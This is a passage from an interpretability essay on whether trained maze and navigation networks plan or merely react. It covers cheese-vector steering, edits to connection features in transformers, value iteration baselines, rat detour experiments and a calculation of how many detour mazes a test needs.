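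The distance from cheese to corner mattered most, and accuracy fell to 75.9% without it. In one maze the mouse went four squares out of its way for cheese near the corner, but in another it wouldn't go even two for cheese further from the corner.

The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese has attracted more interest, because a planner that discounts later rewards should be affected only by the number of steps. Mini and colleagues took the influence of straight-line distance as a sign that seeing cheese nearby triggers its pursuit. That fits a reactive policy, but the evidence is thin. The two measures correlate at 0.886, so their effects are hard to separate, and Mini and colleagues were more cautious about straight-line distance than about the number of steps. They ran the same regression on all thirteen networks that ever sought cheese away from the corner. More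 steps made success less likely in every network, but straight-line distance had no weight in three and the opposite effect in a fourth. In the discussion under their original post, they also reported that including it did not improve some of the regressions on a second set of 10,000 runs.

The effect of the number of steps is better established, and it is evidence against the simplest stimulus-response mappings. In two mazes with the same straight-line distances, the mouse was far less likely to go to the cheese when the path to it was longer. The network's behavior must therefore depend on the path, or at least on the walls that lengthen it.

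### Channels that signal a direction

A follow-up analysis from July 2023 looked at the last convolutional layer, which is much closer to the output. It began by comparing two mazes that differ in a single wall, searching for channels that responded differently. The path to the cheese starts upward in one maze and to the right in the other. The total activation of channel 121 was high when the path led up, and that of channel 73 was high when it led right.

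With the cheese in the training region, these signals were nearly always correct. At decision squares where channel 73 was high, the mouse went right 98% of the time, and right led to the cheese in all of those cases. With the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went right 98% of the time, but right led to the cheese in only 33% of cases and to the corner in 65%. Switching channel 121 off in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where going up is seldom useful, raised the share of mazes in which the mouse found the cheese from 40% to 52%.

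The follow-up proposed that many separate components each push toward a direction and that the final layers add up these pushes. A planner would also need late channels of this kind to turn its choice into a move, even though they look like a stimulus-response mapping. The finding shows that the network has often determined the direction to the corner by the last convolutional layer, but not how it did so.

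In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) studied a network from the same family in mazes without cheese. In one maze, it moved up with a probability above 80%. They then drew a maze in which the mouse could go up, or go left along the path that led to the top-right corner, and it went left with 96% probability. One hand-drawn maze is little evidence, but the result rules out the rule "go up or right wherever the way is open" for this network. A stimulus-response mapping that takes in more of the walls could still produce this behavior.

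### What a whole walk adds

The best evidence for a goal is that one edit can steer an entire walk. The edited activation specifies a place and contains nothing about the walls, yet the mouse takes different turns in different mazes and often arrives. This rules out a policy that reacts only to the target's location. The edit also works for some places where the cheese never appeared in training. However the later layers work, they combine a location with a new layout, often producing a correct path.

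Either a planner or a reactive policy that uses the positions of the target and walls could do that. But the architecture makes the simplest form of planning unlikely. Only seven convolutional layers lie between the edited activation and the final, fully connected layers, and each convolutional layer passes information only between neighbouring positions on its grid. Value iteration carries value one step further with each pass, so seven layers would be too few to work back along a long, winding path. The network could still plan in some compressed form, for example if earlier layers had already reduced the walls to a few regions and the links between them.

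Mini and colleagues concluded that the network pursues several goals and that features of the maze determine which one. They cited its predictable choices at decision squares and their ability to change its two main tendencies separately. Turner, who supervised the project, made a second vector from the difference in activations between two mazes, one of which had an extra corridor to the extreme top-right corner. Adding this vector drew the mouse to that corner, including in some mazes where it had previously stopped short. The vector often worked in other mazes too, although one from a small maze could send the mouse to the middle of a larger one. Adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects at once. Like the cheese vector, the top-right vector worked in only one direction. Subtracting it didn't keep the mouse away from the corner, and Turner had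 no explanation for this.

Describing the mouse as having several goals fits its behaviour better than saying it wants only the cheese or only the corner, but doesn't show whether it plans or reacts. A stimulus-response mapping in which nearby cheese and the corner each attract the mouse would produce the same predictable choices, and an experimenter could weaken or strengthen each attraction separately.

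Orderly preferences don't distinguish a stable goal from a stimulus-response mapping either. Brown and Young fitted a single score to each object for their maze agents and used the scores to predict which of two objects an agent would reach first more often. The predictions were correct for 89.73% of the pairs left out of the fitting. Each pair's result came from 100 mazes, so the influence of distance and position that Mini and colleagues found would largely have averaged out. An agent with a fixed attraction to each shape and colour could produce equally orderly results without planning.

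### Mazes without loops

The maze design also limits what these walks can show. The generator produces mazes without loops, so exactly one path connects any two squares. That path may be long and may start in the wrong direction, but the mouse never has to choose between two routes. If a passage on the way to the cheese closes, there is no detour and the cheese becomes unreachable, so Edit 2 from the six-square maze has no counterpart here.

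Finding the path in such a maze is also easier than planning in general. One can shade every dead end that contains neither the mouse nor the cheese, then shade the dead ends this creates, and repeat until only the path is left. Each step depends only on a square and its neighbours, which suits convolutional layers, and the procedure never compares routes. A network that had learned a partial version of it would follow a moved target through unfamiliar mazes and look very much like a planner. Distinguishing the two would require testing the network in mazes with loops and editing the walls.

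### A false belief or a new goal

Even if the mouse walked to the edited square every time, we would not know what the edit had changed. The mouse may still have the goal of reaching the cheese but a false belief about where it is. Or the eleven channels may specify a destination, which is normally where the cheese is, and the edit may have given the mouse a new one. The mouse would make the same moves in either case.

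A reader of Mini and colleagues' original post asked why channel 55 should count as part of a motivation and not just as a belief about where the cheese is. Mini and colleagues replied that by "cheese-seeking motivation" they meant roughly the part of the computation that attracts the mouse to a target region, where the target follows the cheese if there is any. Under that definition, changing where the mouse represents the cheese as being also changes its motivation. Another reply described the channels as perceptual gates, each of which starts a cheese-seeking computation under slightly different conditions. *High level interpretability*, a 2023 post on detecting an agent's objectives, similarly argues that in complex environments an objective probably has to include information about the current situation, such as where the cheese is.

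This usage is reasonable, but it makes the claim of a goal much weaker, because even a reactive policy that turns towards represented cheese has a motivation in this sense.

The ambiguity also affects an older test. In *Vector-based Navigation using Grid-like Representations in Artificial Agents* (2018), Banino, Barry and colleagues took the stored code for the goal's location, a separate input to their agent's policy network, and replaced it with the code for a random place. The agent went straight to that place and circled it, although the goal was not there.

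The cheese vector gives some support to the belief description, since it behaves like information about whether cheese is present, not like a setting for how strongly the network seeks it. But the maze network uses the cheese's location only to go there, so no other behaviour could distinguish a false belief from a new destination. An agent that uses an object's location in more than one way would allow a better test.

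Heist, a game from the same collection as the mazes, is a possible setting for this test. The agent has to collect up to three keys in a fixed order (blue, green, red) to open locks on the way to a gem. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* aimed to extend the work on cheese channels to this game. An experimenter could move the green key in the agent's map while the agent still needs the blue one. If the edited feature is a belief about the green key's location, the agent should fetch the blue key first and then go to the false location. If the feature marks the current destination, the agent should go to the false location at once.

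## Changing the layout to one the agent never met

When an edit moves the target but leaves the maze unchanged, the agent has an obvious response, such as going up or right where possible if the cheese is up and to the right. Closing a passage has no such obvious response, because the correct action depends on how places connect. In the six-square maze, closing the passage between A and G1 (Edit 2) reverses the correct turn at S, although nothing next to S has changed. In a larger maze, a closed passage thirty steps away could decide the next move, while a nearby one could make no difference because there is another way round. An agent that only combines the target's direction with the nearest walls will therefore often go wrong.

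A reactive policy that takes the whole layout as input could still respond correctly to a wall edit if training covered similar layouts. Correct rerouting is therefore stronger evidence against a reactive policy when the edited layout is less like those in training.

### Grades of novelty

The mildest grade is a new maze made by the same generator, with the same settings, as the training mazes. To check that it is new, the experimenter compares the edited layout, with its start and target, against the training mazes, including rotations and mirror images if training used them. The comparison has to use the edited layout because opening a wall in a new maze can turn it into one from training. On very small grids, such as the six-square maze, training may already have covered every layout.

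A new combination of familiar features is a more demanding test. The agent has seen a particular connection closed and has seen the target on a particular square, but never both in the same maze. Random generators rarely leave out such a combination. A loop-free maze on a 5-by-5 grid closes 16 of the 40 possible connections, so in 100,000 mazes a given closed connection and a given target square coincide about 1,600 times. The experimenter therefore has to withhold the combination before training starts, then count occurrences in the training data to check that each feature is common and the pair never occurs.

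A layout outside the training range has a property that no training maze had, such as more squares, more open connections or a loop. The experimenter confirms this by checking the generator's settings or measuring the property across the training data. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) found in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* that the choice of property matters a great deal. They tested two networks that other researchers had trained on 50,000 loop-free mazes of 25 squares, each starting in a dead end. Both networks apply the same layers repeatedly, so they can run for longer on harder mazes.

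With enough repetitions, one of the networks solved every test maze up to 2,500 squares, a hundred times the training size. But when the start could have more than one open neighbour, its accuracy on mazes of the original size fell from 100% to 72%. Loops in the maze also reduced its accuracy sharply, and running the network for longer didn't help.

The network fails on loops because it behaves much like dead-end filling, the procedure that shades dead ends until only the path is left. Knutson and colleagues found that the two gave the same answer on 98.8% of about 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops, including when that answer was wrong. The match isn't complete, because dead-end filling would have solved the mazes with open starts. Still, it shows that a network can solve mazes of sizes far outside its training range without comparing two routes. Mazes with loops are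 therefore more useful than mazes of new sizes for separating planners from reactive policies.

### Switching connections on and off

*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct edits to a model's representation of a layout. A transformer is a network that reads a sequence of symbols and predicts the next one, using components called attention heads to draw on earlier positions. Here the sequence lists the open connections between neighbouring squares of a maze in random order, with a semicolon after each, and then names the start and the target. The model continues with the squares of the path. The training mazes were 5-by-5 or sparser 6-by-6 ones, all without loops.

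Spies and colleagues studied the best two models from a large search, nicknamed Stan and Terry. Stan solved 96.6% of mazes and Terry 94.3%. Stan learned a separate code for each position in the text, while Terry encodes position with a fixed scheme based on rotations.

In both models, attention heads in the first layer combine information about the two squares of a connection at the semicolon that follows it. To find the features this produces, Spies and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They fitted a small classifier for each connection to learn which features indicated its presence. Terry had one feature per connection, while Stan also had a general feature that all connections shared.

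To add a connection, the researchers set its feature to the highest value they had seen in a small set of mazes. They did this at every semicolon, because a connection missing from the text has no semicolon. To remove a connection, they set its feature to zero. They ran 200 examples for each connection and scored the edits on mazes the model had solved beforehand. An edit succeeded if the model's path fitted the edited maze.

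Adding connections worked better than removing them. Spies and colleagues suggest that the model relies more on signs that a connection is present than on signs that it is absent. The text may also contribute, because it still lists a removed connection and later layers could read it from there, whereas nothing in the text contradicts an added connection. A test that forces a detour therefore depends on the less reliable edit, since it must remove a connection, while a test that opens a shortcut only has to add one.

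The successful additions are impressive because the model had to choose between two routes, which never happened in training. An added connection that shortens an existing route must close a loop, since its two ends were already joined. Dead-end filling would leave both routes in the answer. However, a reactive rule could explain many of the successes. If the model tends to step to the connected square nearest the target in a straight line, it will take many shortcuts without comparing route lengths. A more demanding edit would add a connection that initially leads away from the target but makes the whole route shorter.

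Stan could sometimes use a layout that it could not read. Switching on a connection's specific feature worked in 35% of cases, even at semicolons that belonged to other connections. This edit adds the connection without lengthening the text. Every removal failed, but those tests started from texts with one connection more than Stan could handle, and Stan failed on such texts even without the edit. The extra text occupied positions for which Stan had learned no useful code. An agent's failure on an unfamiliar input is therefore weak evidence that it could not find a route through the same layout.

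These edits show that the models use their map of connections to produce paths. They don't test whether either model has a learned goal, because the text names the target every time and training taught the models to write the path to it. A better subject would be an agent that learned from reward what to pursue, such as the networks that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, where experimenters have made walls appear and disappear. Spies and colleagues also did not try the same edits on a reactive network, so nobody knows how many it would have passed.

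### Later edits to maps and states

An edit to a connection might change the map that the model computes from, or it might only make the model more likely to name the two squares it joins. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) designed a control for this problem in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They trained language models to track a hidden state through a series of moves and write down the state after each one. They changed the internal value of one written state without changing the text. In two versions of the task, the model's next state followed from the edited value in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% for random edits. When they kept the edit but swapped the next move, the model's next state changed to fit the new move.

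The equivalent in a maze is to keep the added connection and change the target. A model that uses the connection as part of a map should take it only when it shortens the route to the target. If the edit merely pushes the model towards the squares it connects, the model should name those squares for other targets too.

Shih and colleagues also found that an edit can be unnaturally large. In two word tasks, they tested a common steering method, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's activations. The patterns that worked were 77 and 26 times as large as the typical natural change, and edits of natural size did little. An experimenter who wants only the layout to be new should therefore keep edited values within the range that real mazes produce.

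Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) changed a whole layout at once in *Belief or Circuitry?* They gave the language model Llama-3.1-8B long random walks through a network of words, arranged as either a grid or a ring. They then copied activations from a grid run into a ring run that ended on the same word, which shifted the model's predictions towards that word's neighbours in the grid. To test whether the model was merely copying word pairs it had seen in the text, they separately scored the grid connections that had never occurred in the ring run's text. The predictions shifted towards these too, though only in later layers. This is a useful check for novelty, but it doesn't rule out copying, because the activations came from a grid run whose long walk had probably included those connections.

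*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) gives the best evidence so far that a model's map of connections can be separate from its planning. It examines a model trained on random walks through Manhattan. The model receives an origin, a destination and the turns so far, and predicts the next turn. Earlier researchers had inferred from its illegal turns that its street map was incoherent.

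Beckmann and colleagues switched the model's represented position between two intersections that were each one move from the same destination but required different moves to reach it. The model then made the right move for the new position in 93.0% of 200 cases, compared with 0.0% without the edit and 8.0% with the features of random intersections. They also activated an intersection's feature, supplied a move, and recorded which other intersection's feature grew most. For 76.6% of streets, that feature belonged to the correct next intersection. This is evidence of a world model in the narrow sense that the model represents where moves lead.

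Yet the model picks its turns much more simply. One mechanism favours turns that are legal at the current intersection, and another, which Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, favours turns that point towards the destination. When they removed the compass, the turns stayed legal but the model had great difficulty reaching distant destinations. Taking a legal turn towards the goal is close to a reactive rule, though a model with a faithful map can still follow it. Training on random walks did little to encourage a better method, so a model trained on shortest routes might choose its turns differently. The streets of Manhattan also never changed, so this experiment tests whether the model uses its map, not whether it can navigate a new layout.

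The illegal turns show why range checks should cover several properties together. Many came late in a ride, when the destination was still far away. States at least 60 moves into a ride and at least 20 moves from the destination made up 0.1% of states in ordinary rides but 5.4% in the earlier researchers' test. In those states the model's map was still intact, but its signal for its own position weakened and features of other intersections interfered with that signal.

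Other attempts have failed to find a place in the network to edit. Arghal and colleagues took activations from runs where the agent or the goal was elsewhere and copied them into their grid-navigating language model. Copying one layer at a time changed none of the model's 456 actions. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), Rodrigues and Kang studied a recurrent network (one that applies the same layers repeatedly) that solves large mazes. They could read walls and path squares from its activations using probes, but deleting the directions the probes had found had about as much effect as deleting random ones.

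### How well reactive networks do in new mazes

Even a clean, successful edit to an unfamiliar layout is open to the objection that reactive networks also find their way through mazes they have never seen. The classic measurement is in *Value Iteration Networks* (2016), for which Tamar, Wu and colleagues built a network with a planning computation inside it. Each pass through its central layer amounts to one round of the planner's equation for $V^*$, and the network makes enough passes to cover the whole map.

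They compared it with two reactive networks. One had five convolutional layers. The other had three, with first-layer filters that spanned the whole map so that information about the target could reach every square at once. All three networks learned by imitating optimal moves on maps with randomly placed obstacles, and were tested on new maps from the same generator. A run succeeded if the network reached the target without hitting an obstacle.

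| Grid size | Planning network | Reactive network, five layers | Reactive network, map-wide filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 99.6% | 97.9% | 97.3% |
| 16 × 16 | 99.3% | 87.6% | 88.3% |
| 28 × 28 | 97.0% | 74.2% | 76.6% |

An agent that solved 95% of new 8-by-8 maps would have done worse than either reactive network. At 28 by 28, the same score would beat the stronger network by about 18 percentage points. The maps are equally new at both sizes, so novelty alone doesn't determine how strongly success counts as evidence against a stimulus-response mapping.

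The planning network's advantage appears only over whole routes. On the largest maps, its single moves differed from the optimal demonstration 11% of the time, compared with 9% for the reactive network with map-wide filters. It still reached the target far more often, because its errors tended to occur where they mattered less.

The margin also depends on how the networks learn. When Tamar and colleagues trained networks by trial and error instead of imitation, the planning network solved 82.5% of new 16-by-16 maps and a reactive one solved 33.1%. They acknowledge that a reactive policy could in principle learn every task, given a rich enough network and data that covers all possible configurations.

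The planning network's repeated passes made it much deeper than its rivals, so depth is a confounding factor. Tamar and colleagues tested a version in which each pass had its own weights. It solved 95.6% of the 16-by-16 maps, so most of the planning network's lead at that size does not depend on repeating the same computation. With a fifth of the training data, this version solved 91.9%, against 98.2% for the original. *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (2021) reports that recurrent and ordinary networks of equal depth, from 8 to 44 layers, did almost equally well on mazes. A network with enough layers could carry value back from the target without recurrence, so an experimenter can't assume that such a network is reactive.

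Newer comparisons use harder mazes and show a much wider gap. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, reports results on 30-by-30 mazes whose shortest paths are more than 110 steps long, with 1,000 mazes for training and 1,000 for testing. A network that predicted the path in one pass solved 0.0% of the test mazes, while two recurrent networks solved 74.5% and 85.3%. In November 2026, *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* corrected an error in the training data and reported 94.5% for the better of these two designs and 94.2% for a simplified version. Many of these mazes have several shortest paths, and the rotated and mirrored copies had not followed the same rule for choosing among them.

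The 94-point gap doesn't measure the benefit of planning. The one-pass score predates the correction. It also counts only perfect paths, so a network that got each of 110 path squares right 95% of the time, independently, would solve fewer than one maze in 200. A variant of the 85.3% network that mixed information between squares in a different way also solved 0.0%, so recurrence didn't guarantee success. Rodrigues and Kang found that the 74.5% network forms most of its route in the first of its sixteen rounds of updates, so even a recurrent network's success doesn't show a long search.

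Networks built to plan can fail on new mazes too. *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning* (2022) trained value iteration networks on only 5 to 40 mazes, and they did not generalize to new ones. *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning* (2024) reports that the original value iteration network solved fewer than 40% of 100-by-100 mazes, even when the route was at most 100 steps long. Success or failure on a new layout therefore does not by itself show whether an agent plans or reacts. Success is evidence for planning only to the extent that the agent outperforms a reactive baseline on the same edits.

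### Building a reactive baseline

The baseline should learn from the same mazes as the agent, in the same number and with the same rotated or mirrored copies, because small differences matter. When Knutson and colleagues retrained their networks on mazes where each wall had only a 1% chance of being opened, which can create loops, accuracy across their varied test mazes jumped. A baseline trained only on mazes without loops would look unfairly weak beside an agent trained on a few mazes with them.

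The baseline also needs as inputs the position, target and connections that the agent represents, because a baseline that sees only the picture or text never receives a world-state edit. For Terry, these inputs would be the connection features from the autoencoder and the named start and target. The experimenter trains the baseline to give the correct next move on unedited mazes, then changes the same feature in its input as in the agent. A second copy, trained to imitate the agent's moves, can show whether a reactive policy would also reproduce the agent's mistakes.

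The baseline must have no search and no recurrence, and it should also be shallow. A five-layer network whose filters cover only neighbouring squares can't work back from a passage thirty steps away, but it might fail simply because the relevant wall is too far away for it to detect. Map-wide filters in the first layer, as in Tamar and colleagues' second reactive network, rule out that explanation. Knutson and colleagues' baseline had no recurrence, but its 30 layers are enough to work back along many routes in a maze of 25 squares, so it is a good control for recurrence but a doubtful one for planning.

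Within those limits, the baseline should be as strong as possible, with about as many weights as the agent and as much tuning. Rodrigues and Kang show one way to match networks, though they tested it only on Sudoku. Their one-pass and recurrent networks had the same input and output layers, used the same data and were roughly the same size. The recurrent networks kept improving over 16 steps, while the one-pass network did not improve.

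Researchers should also test a known planner on the edits, giving it the same represented position, target and connections. If exact value iteration on those features can't find the route, either the features are incomplete or the edit has made the target unreachable, so the agent's failure isn't evidence about whether it plans. If the planner succeeds and the baseline mostly fails, the edit can distinguish between the two explanations, especially when the new route takes several steps that a reactive policy would get wrong.

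## Requiring a detour of several steps

A reactive policy that usually picks the right branch will often pass a test with a single fork. It will pass less often when there are more forks, because one wrong turn is enough to fail. But a policy that always heads for the target can get every turn right if they all lead towards it. A detour therefore best distinguishes a planner from a reactive policy when the first correct move leads away from the target, several choices must all be right, and nothing visible at a fork marks the correct branch.

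In the maze below, the agent starts at A, the target is at T, and an edit makes the agent represent the passage marked x as closed.

```
o-o-o-o-o
|       |
o-o-o-o o
|       |
J-A-o-oxT
|       |
o       o
|       |
o       o
|       |
o-o-o-o-o
```

Before the edit, the best route is three moves east. With x closed, the agent has to go back one move to the junction J, from which two routes lead to T. The northern route takes eight moves from J and the southern one takes ten, so the best route from A takes nine. Along this route, the agent's distance from the target, counted in rows and columns, is 3, 4, 5, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0.

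The rule "reduce the distance to the target" takes the agent two squares east to the closed way, where it gets stuck. If the rule also allows a step back when no open move brings the agent closer, the agent repeatedly steps back and then returns east to the closed way, because going east reduces the distance. The agent would do badly even if it started at J, where north and south both raise the distance from 4 to 5. If it went north, after one square it would turn east into the side passage, which ends after three squares.

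The second open route also rules out dead-end filling, the shortcut that closely imitated one of the maze networks. It would remove the side passage but leave both the northern and southern routes, and choosing between them requires some comparison of their lengths.

One maze is still not enough, because the rule "if x is closed, go back and turn north" solves it. The experimenter should vary the lengths of the routes, so that junctions that look the same sometimes require turning north and sometimes south. The score should also count only the agent's first choice at each junction. Otherwise an agent that tries every dead end will eventually pass.

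### Detour tests on animals

Animal psychologists developed this logic long before anyone edited a neural network. *Detour Behavior of Mice Trained with Transparent, Semitransparent and Opaque Barriers* traces current tasks back to Wolfgang Köhler, who noticed that a dog kept pushing against a small wire fence when an object it strongly wanted lay directly behind the fence. The dog could see the object but had to move away from it to reach it. The dog may have been unable to resist the direct approach, so its failure doesn't show that it couldn't work out the way round.

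In a 1930 experiment by Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik, rats had to infer which paths a barrier had closed. *Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model* (Martinet, Sheynikhovich and colleagues, 2011) describes the maze and repeats the experiment with simulated rats. Three paths of increasing length led from the start to the food, and paths 1 and 2 shared a stretch. A barrier at point A closed only path 1, while one at point B, on the shared stretch, closed both paths 1 and 2.

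In Martinet and colleagues' version of the schedule, training lasted 14 days, with 12 runs a day. The first day established a preference for path 1. On most later runs, the animal met a barrier at A, returned to the first intersection and learned to take path 2. In the seven test runs, it met a barrier at B instead. A habit of taking path 2 whenever path 1 is closed would lead it back to the same barrier. Tolman and Honzik's rats tended to take path 3, as if they had inferred that path 2 was also closed.

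This test has the right structure, but it depends on one choice between two paths, so an animal that guesses will pass half the time. An animal also has time to learn the answer over seven runs. The review *The detour paradigm in animal cognition* lists many studies in which animals improved over repeated trials. The first run after a change is therefore the best evidence of inference.

Martinet and colleagues' simulation also shows that a planner can fail when a detour is too long. Their simulated rats planned by spreading a signal backwards from the goal through a learned map of places, and 40 of them reproduced the real rats' choices. The signal weakened with every place it passed through, so over long routes it faded into noise. In a maze at four times the scale, simulated rats that lacked a second, coarser map were still planning but showed no significant preference for the correct path.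 It therefore makes sense to test detours of several lengths.

### The lamp behind the food

Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946), in *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*, ran a better-known test, now called the sunburst maze. Fifty-six rats learned to cross a round table, enter a walled alley and follow a path with several right-angled turns to some food. After five full runs, the experimenters removed the food and the outer part of the path, closed the alley, and added new paths radiating from the table. Of the 53 rats that chose one of the twelve long paths, 19 (36%) took path 6, which ended four inches from where the entrance to the food box had been. A rat choosing among the twelve at random would have taken it about 8% of the time.

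The only light in the room came from a lamp six inches behind the food box, and it stayed there for the test, so a rat that had learned to run towards the lamp would also have chosen path 6. Tolman and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that the light reached the rats on path 6 from a different angle than in training, and that only five rats in total chose the neighbouring paths 5 and 7, where the light was similar. This is good evidence against a habit tied to one view of the lamp, but weaker evidence against simply steering for the lamp, because path 6 also led closest to it.

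Later experiments have mostly failed to reproduce the result. Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, collected 13 studies with 47 experiments and found above-chance use of the shortcut in only 17% of them. In 32%, the animals preferred a path next to the one they had trained on, and in 26% they had no clear preference. Only 6% of the experiments found that a visual cue such as the light guided the choice. So the lamp, though it undermines the original experiment, doesn't explain what most animals do in this maze. Duvelle and Grieves think many animals repeat a movement they learned to make in that place, which is a stimulus-response habit. They also note that an earlier critic raised similar methodological concerns about Tolman and Honzik's maze.

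People can fail the test too. Wilson and Wilson (2018), in *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, put participants in virtual mazes with the same geometry and no distinctive cue near the goal. The participants did not pick the most direct corridor.

Another weakness of the sunburst maze as a test of planning is that the correct path points straight at the food. An animal that keeps track of the food's direction can therefore choose correctly just by reducing its distance to the food, even if it doesn't know how places connect.

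*Higher-Order Conditioning in the Spatial Domain* gives four conditions for a convincing novel route. The animal must take the route on its first attempt, and earlier reward must not have taught it the behaviour. There must be no available cue that the animal has directly associated with the goal. It also must not be able to find the route just by keeping a running total of its own movements. With small changes, all four conditions apply to world-state edits. For example, the equivalent of the lamp would be a feature inside the network that directly signals the correct move and that the edit changes along with the map.

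### Rats, people and algorithms in the same mazes

de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, put the rival explanations through the same detours as their subjects. Their maze was a square of 10 by 10 floor sections with a hidden goal that never moved. In training all the sections were in place. The experimenters then removed some to leave gaps that closed the direct way, and changed the arrangement 25 times, with ten trials in each. Nine rats ran on a real version, and 18 people walked through a virtual one.

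One simulated agent stored the value of each action in each place, with no record of how places connect. Another learned a model of the maze and searched it for routes, and a third used a successor representation. When the new route led away from the goal or around obstacles, the agent with stored action values often stayed in the same area and failed. The planning agent found better routes once it had learned where the gaps were. The successor-representation agent made errors similar to those of the stored-value agent at first, but learned to avoid dead ends after a few trials.

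To compare the agents with rats and people, de Cothi and colleagues made each agent follow the route a subject had taken. At every step, they calculated the probability of the subject's next move given the agent's values. The successor representation gave the best fit in 70% of human trials and 60% of rat trials, and stored action values gave the worst fit overall. In the early trials of a new layout, people's routes also shared some features with the planner's.

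Rats and people thus became fairly good at detours, but they behaved most like an agent that doesn't search for routes. The step-by-step comparison is worth repeating with artificial agents because it uses the wrong turns as well as the final result. As in the revaluation experiments, though, subjects and simulated agents had to explore to learn about each change, and a world-state edit makes that exploration unnecessary.

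### Detours in Manhattan

The largest detour test on trained networks uses taxi routes in Manhattan, represented as a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained one model on shortest routes, one on shortest routes calculated with altered street lengths, and one on random walks. Later researchers found a faithful street map in one of these models.

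On ordinary trips between new pairs of places, 96% to 99% of the routes were valid, meaning that every turn followed a real street and the route reached its destination. The model trained on shortest routes produced the shortest possible route 97% of the time.

The experimenters then overrode the model's choice at each move with a fixed probability, substituting the legal turn that the model ranked lowest. They ensured that a route of fewer than 100 moves to the destination always remained. The table shows the percentage of valid routes at each replacement rate.

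| Training routes | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99 | 66 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 96 | 64 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 51 |

When the replacements were random legal turns, the results were similar, except that the random-walk model did better at the highest rate, with 74%.

At a replacement rate of 1%, a single unexpected turn seems to have ruined nearly every trip in which it happened, even though the model trained on shortest routes was almost perfect under ordinary conditions. The shortest routes in the training data average about 38 turns, and about 32% of trips of that length would contain at least one replacement ($1 - 0.99^{38}$). The model failed on 34%.

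Vafa and colleagues attributed the failures to incoherent internal maps. Beckmann and colleagues repeated the test and found a different cause for the random-walk model's failures. When 75% of its moves were replaced, the model succeeded on 63% of trips. A single forced move hardly disturbed its internal position signal, but repeated forced moves pushed it into late, far-off states where that signal weakens. Many of its illegal turns also stemmed from these states. When the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct position after every move, the success rate rose to 72%.

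That explanation doesn't work for the models trained on shortest routes. In the smaller of the two, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read the current position for only 13% of intersections, compared with more than 99% in the random-walk model. Both shortest-route models still represented the direction of the destination, yet they almost always failed the test at the 75% rate. Direction was enough for ordinary trips, but not for recovering from forced turns without a reliable map.

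Deeper models seem to do better. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports large gains on the taxi task from adding layers and negligible gains from widening them. In Beckmann and colleagues' comparison, two narrower random-walk models with 48 layers passed 78% and 79% of the trips with 75% replacements. One of them had also learned to predict its own next internal state.

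The taxi test is still not a strong test of planning. The random-walk model relies heavily on its compass. When Beckmann and colleagues removed it, success on trips of 18 to 32 moves fell from 94% to 23%. A rule of taking legal turns towards the destination can succeed despite many forced detours, because the experimenter makes the moves away from the destination and the taxi can often head straight back. In the small maze, the agent has to choose those moves itself. A stronger taxi test would change the model's map to close a long row of streets between the taxi and its destination.

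*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* also restricts its evaluation to pairs of places that don't need longer planning than the training trips did. This is sensible for measuring map quality, because a failure to plan could otherwise look like a bad map. But it removes the most informative trips for judging whether the agent plans.

### How many mazes are enough

Suppose a hypothetical maze has five forks with two branches each, and a run succeeds only if the first choice at every fork is right. If a mistake at one fork does not change the chance of a mistake at another, the probabilities multiply. A guesser succeeds with probability $0.5^5 = 0.031$. A planner that is right 95% of the time at each fork succeeds with probability $0.95^5 = 0.774$, which makes it about 25 times as likely to succeed as the guesser.

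Few trained agents guess, though. A reactive baseline that is right 85% of the time at each fork gets through all five with probability $0.85^5 = 0.444$. The planner is only 1.7 times as likely to succeed as this baseline, so one successful detour is only weak evidence of planning.

Several mazes together can still settle the question. Let $p$ be the planner's chance of success in a maze and $q$ the baseline's. A success multiplies the odds in favour of the planner by $p/q$, and a failure multiplies them by $(1-p)/(1-q)$. Logarithms turn these multiplications into additions. If the agent really is the planner, each maze adds on average

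$$p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

to the logarithm of the odds. With five forks, this is $0.4303 - 0.2035 = 0.2268$. Starting from even odds, reaching 20 to 1 requires a total of $\ln 20 = 2.996$. Dividing by 0.2268 gives 13.2, so the experimenter needs about 14 mazes on average. An unlucky series will take more.

With twelve forks, the planner succeeds 54.0% of the time and the baseline 14.2%. Each maze then adds $0.7212 - 0.2868 = 0.4344$, and about seven mazes are enough. The test is more informative even though the planner fails almost half its runs, because the baseline fails far more often. With these accuracies, each maze is most informative at around 25 forks. Beyond that, the planner succeeds too rarely for more forks to help.

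Scoring each fork separately gives a little more information from the same mazes. After a wrong turn, the experimenter puts the agent on the correct branch and lets it continue. Under the same assumptions, about 60 forks are enough on average, for example twelve mazes with five forks each or five mazes with twelve forks each.

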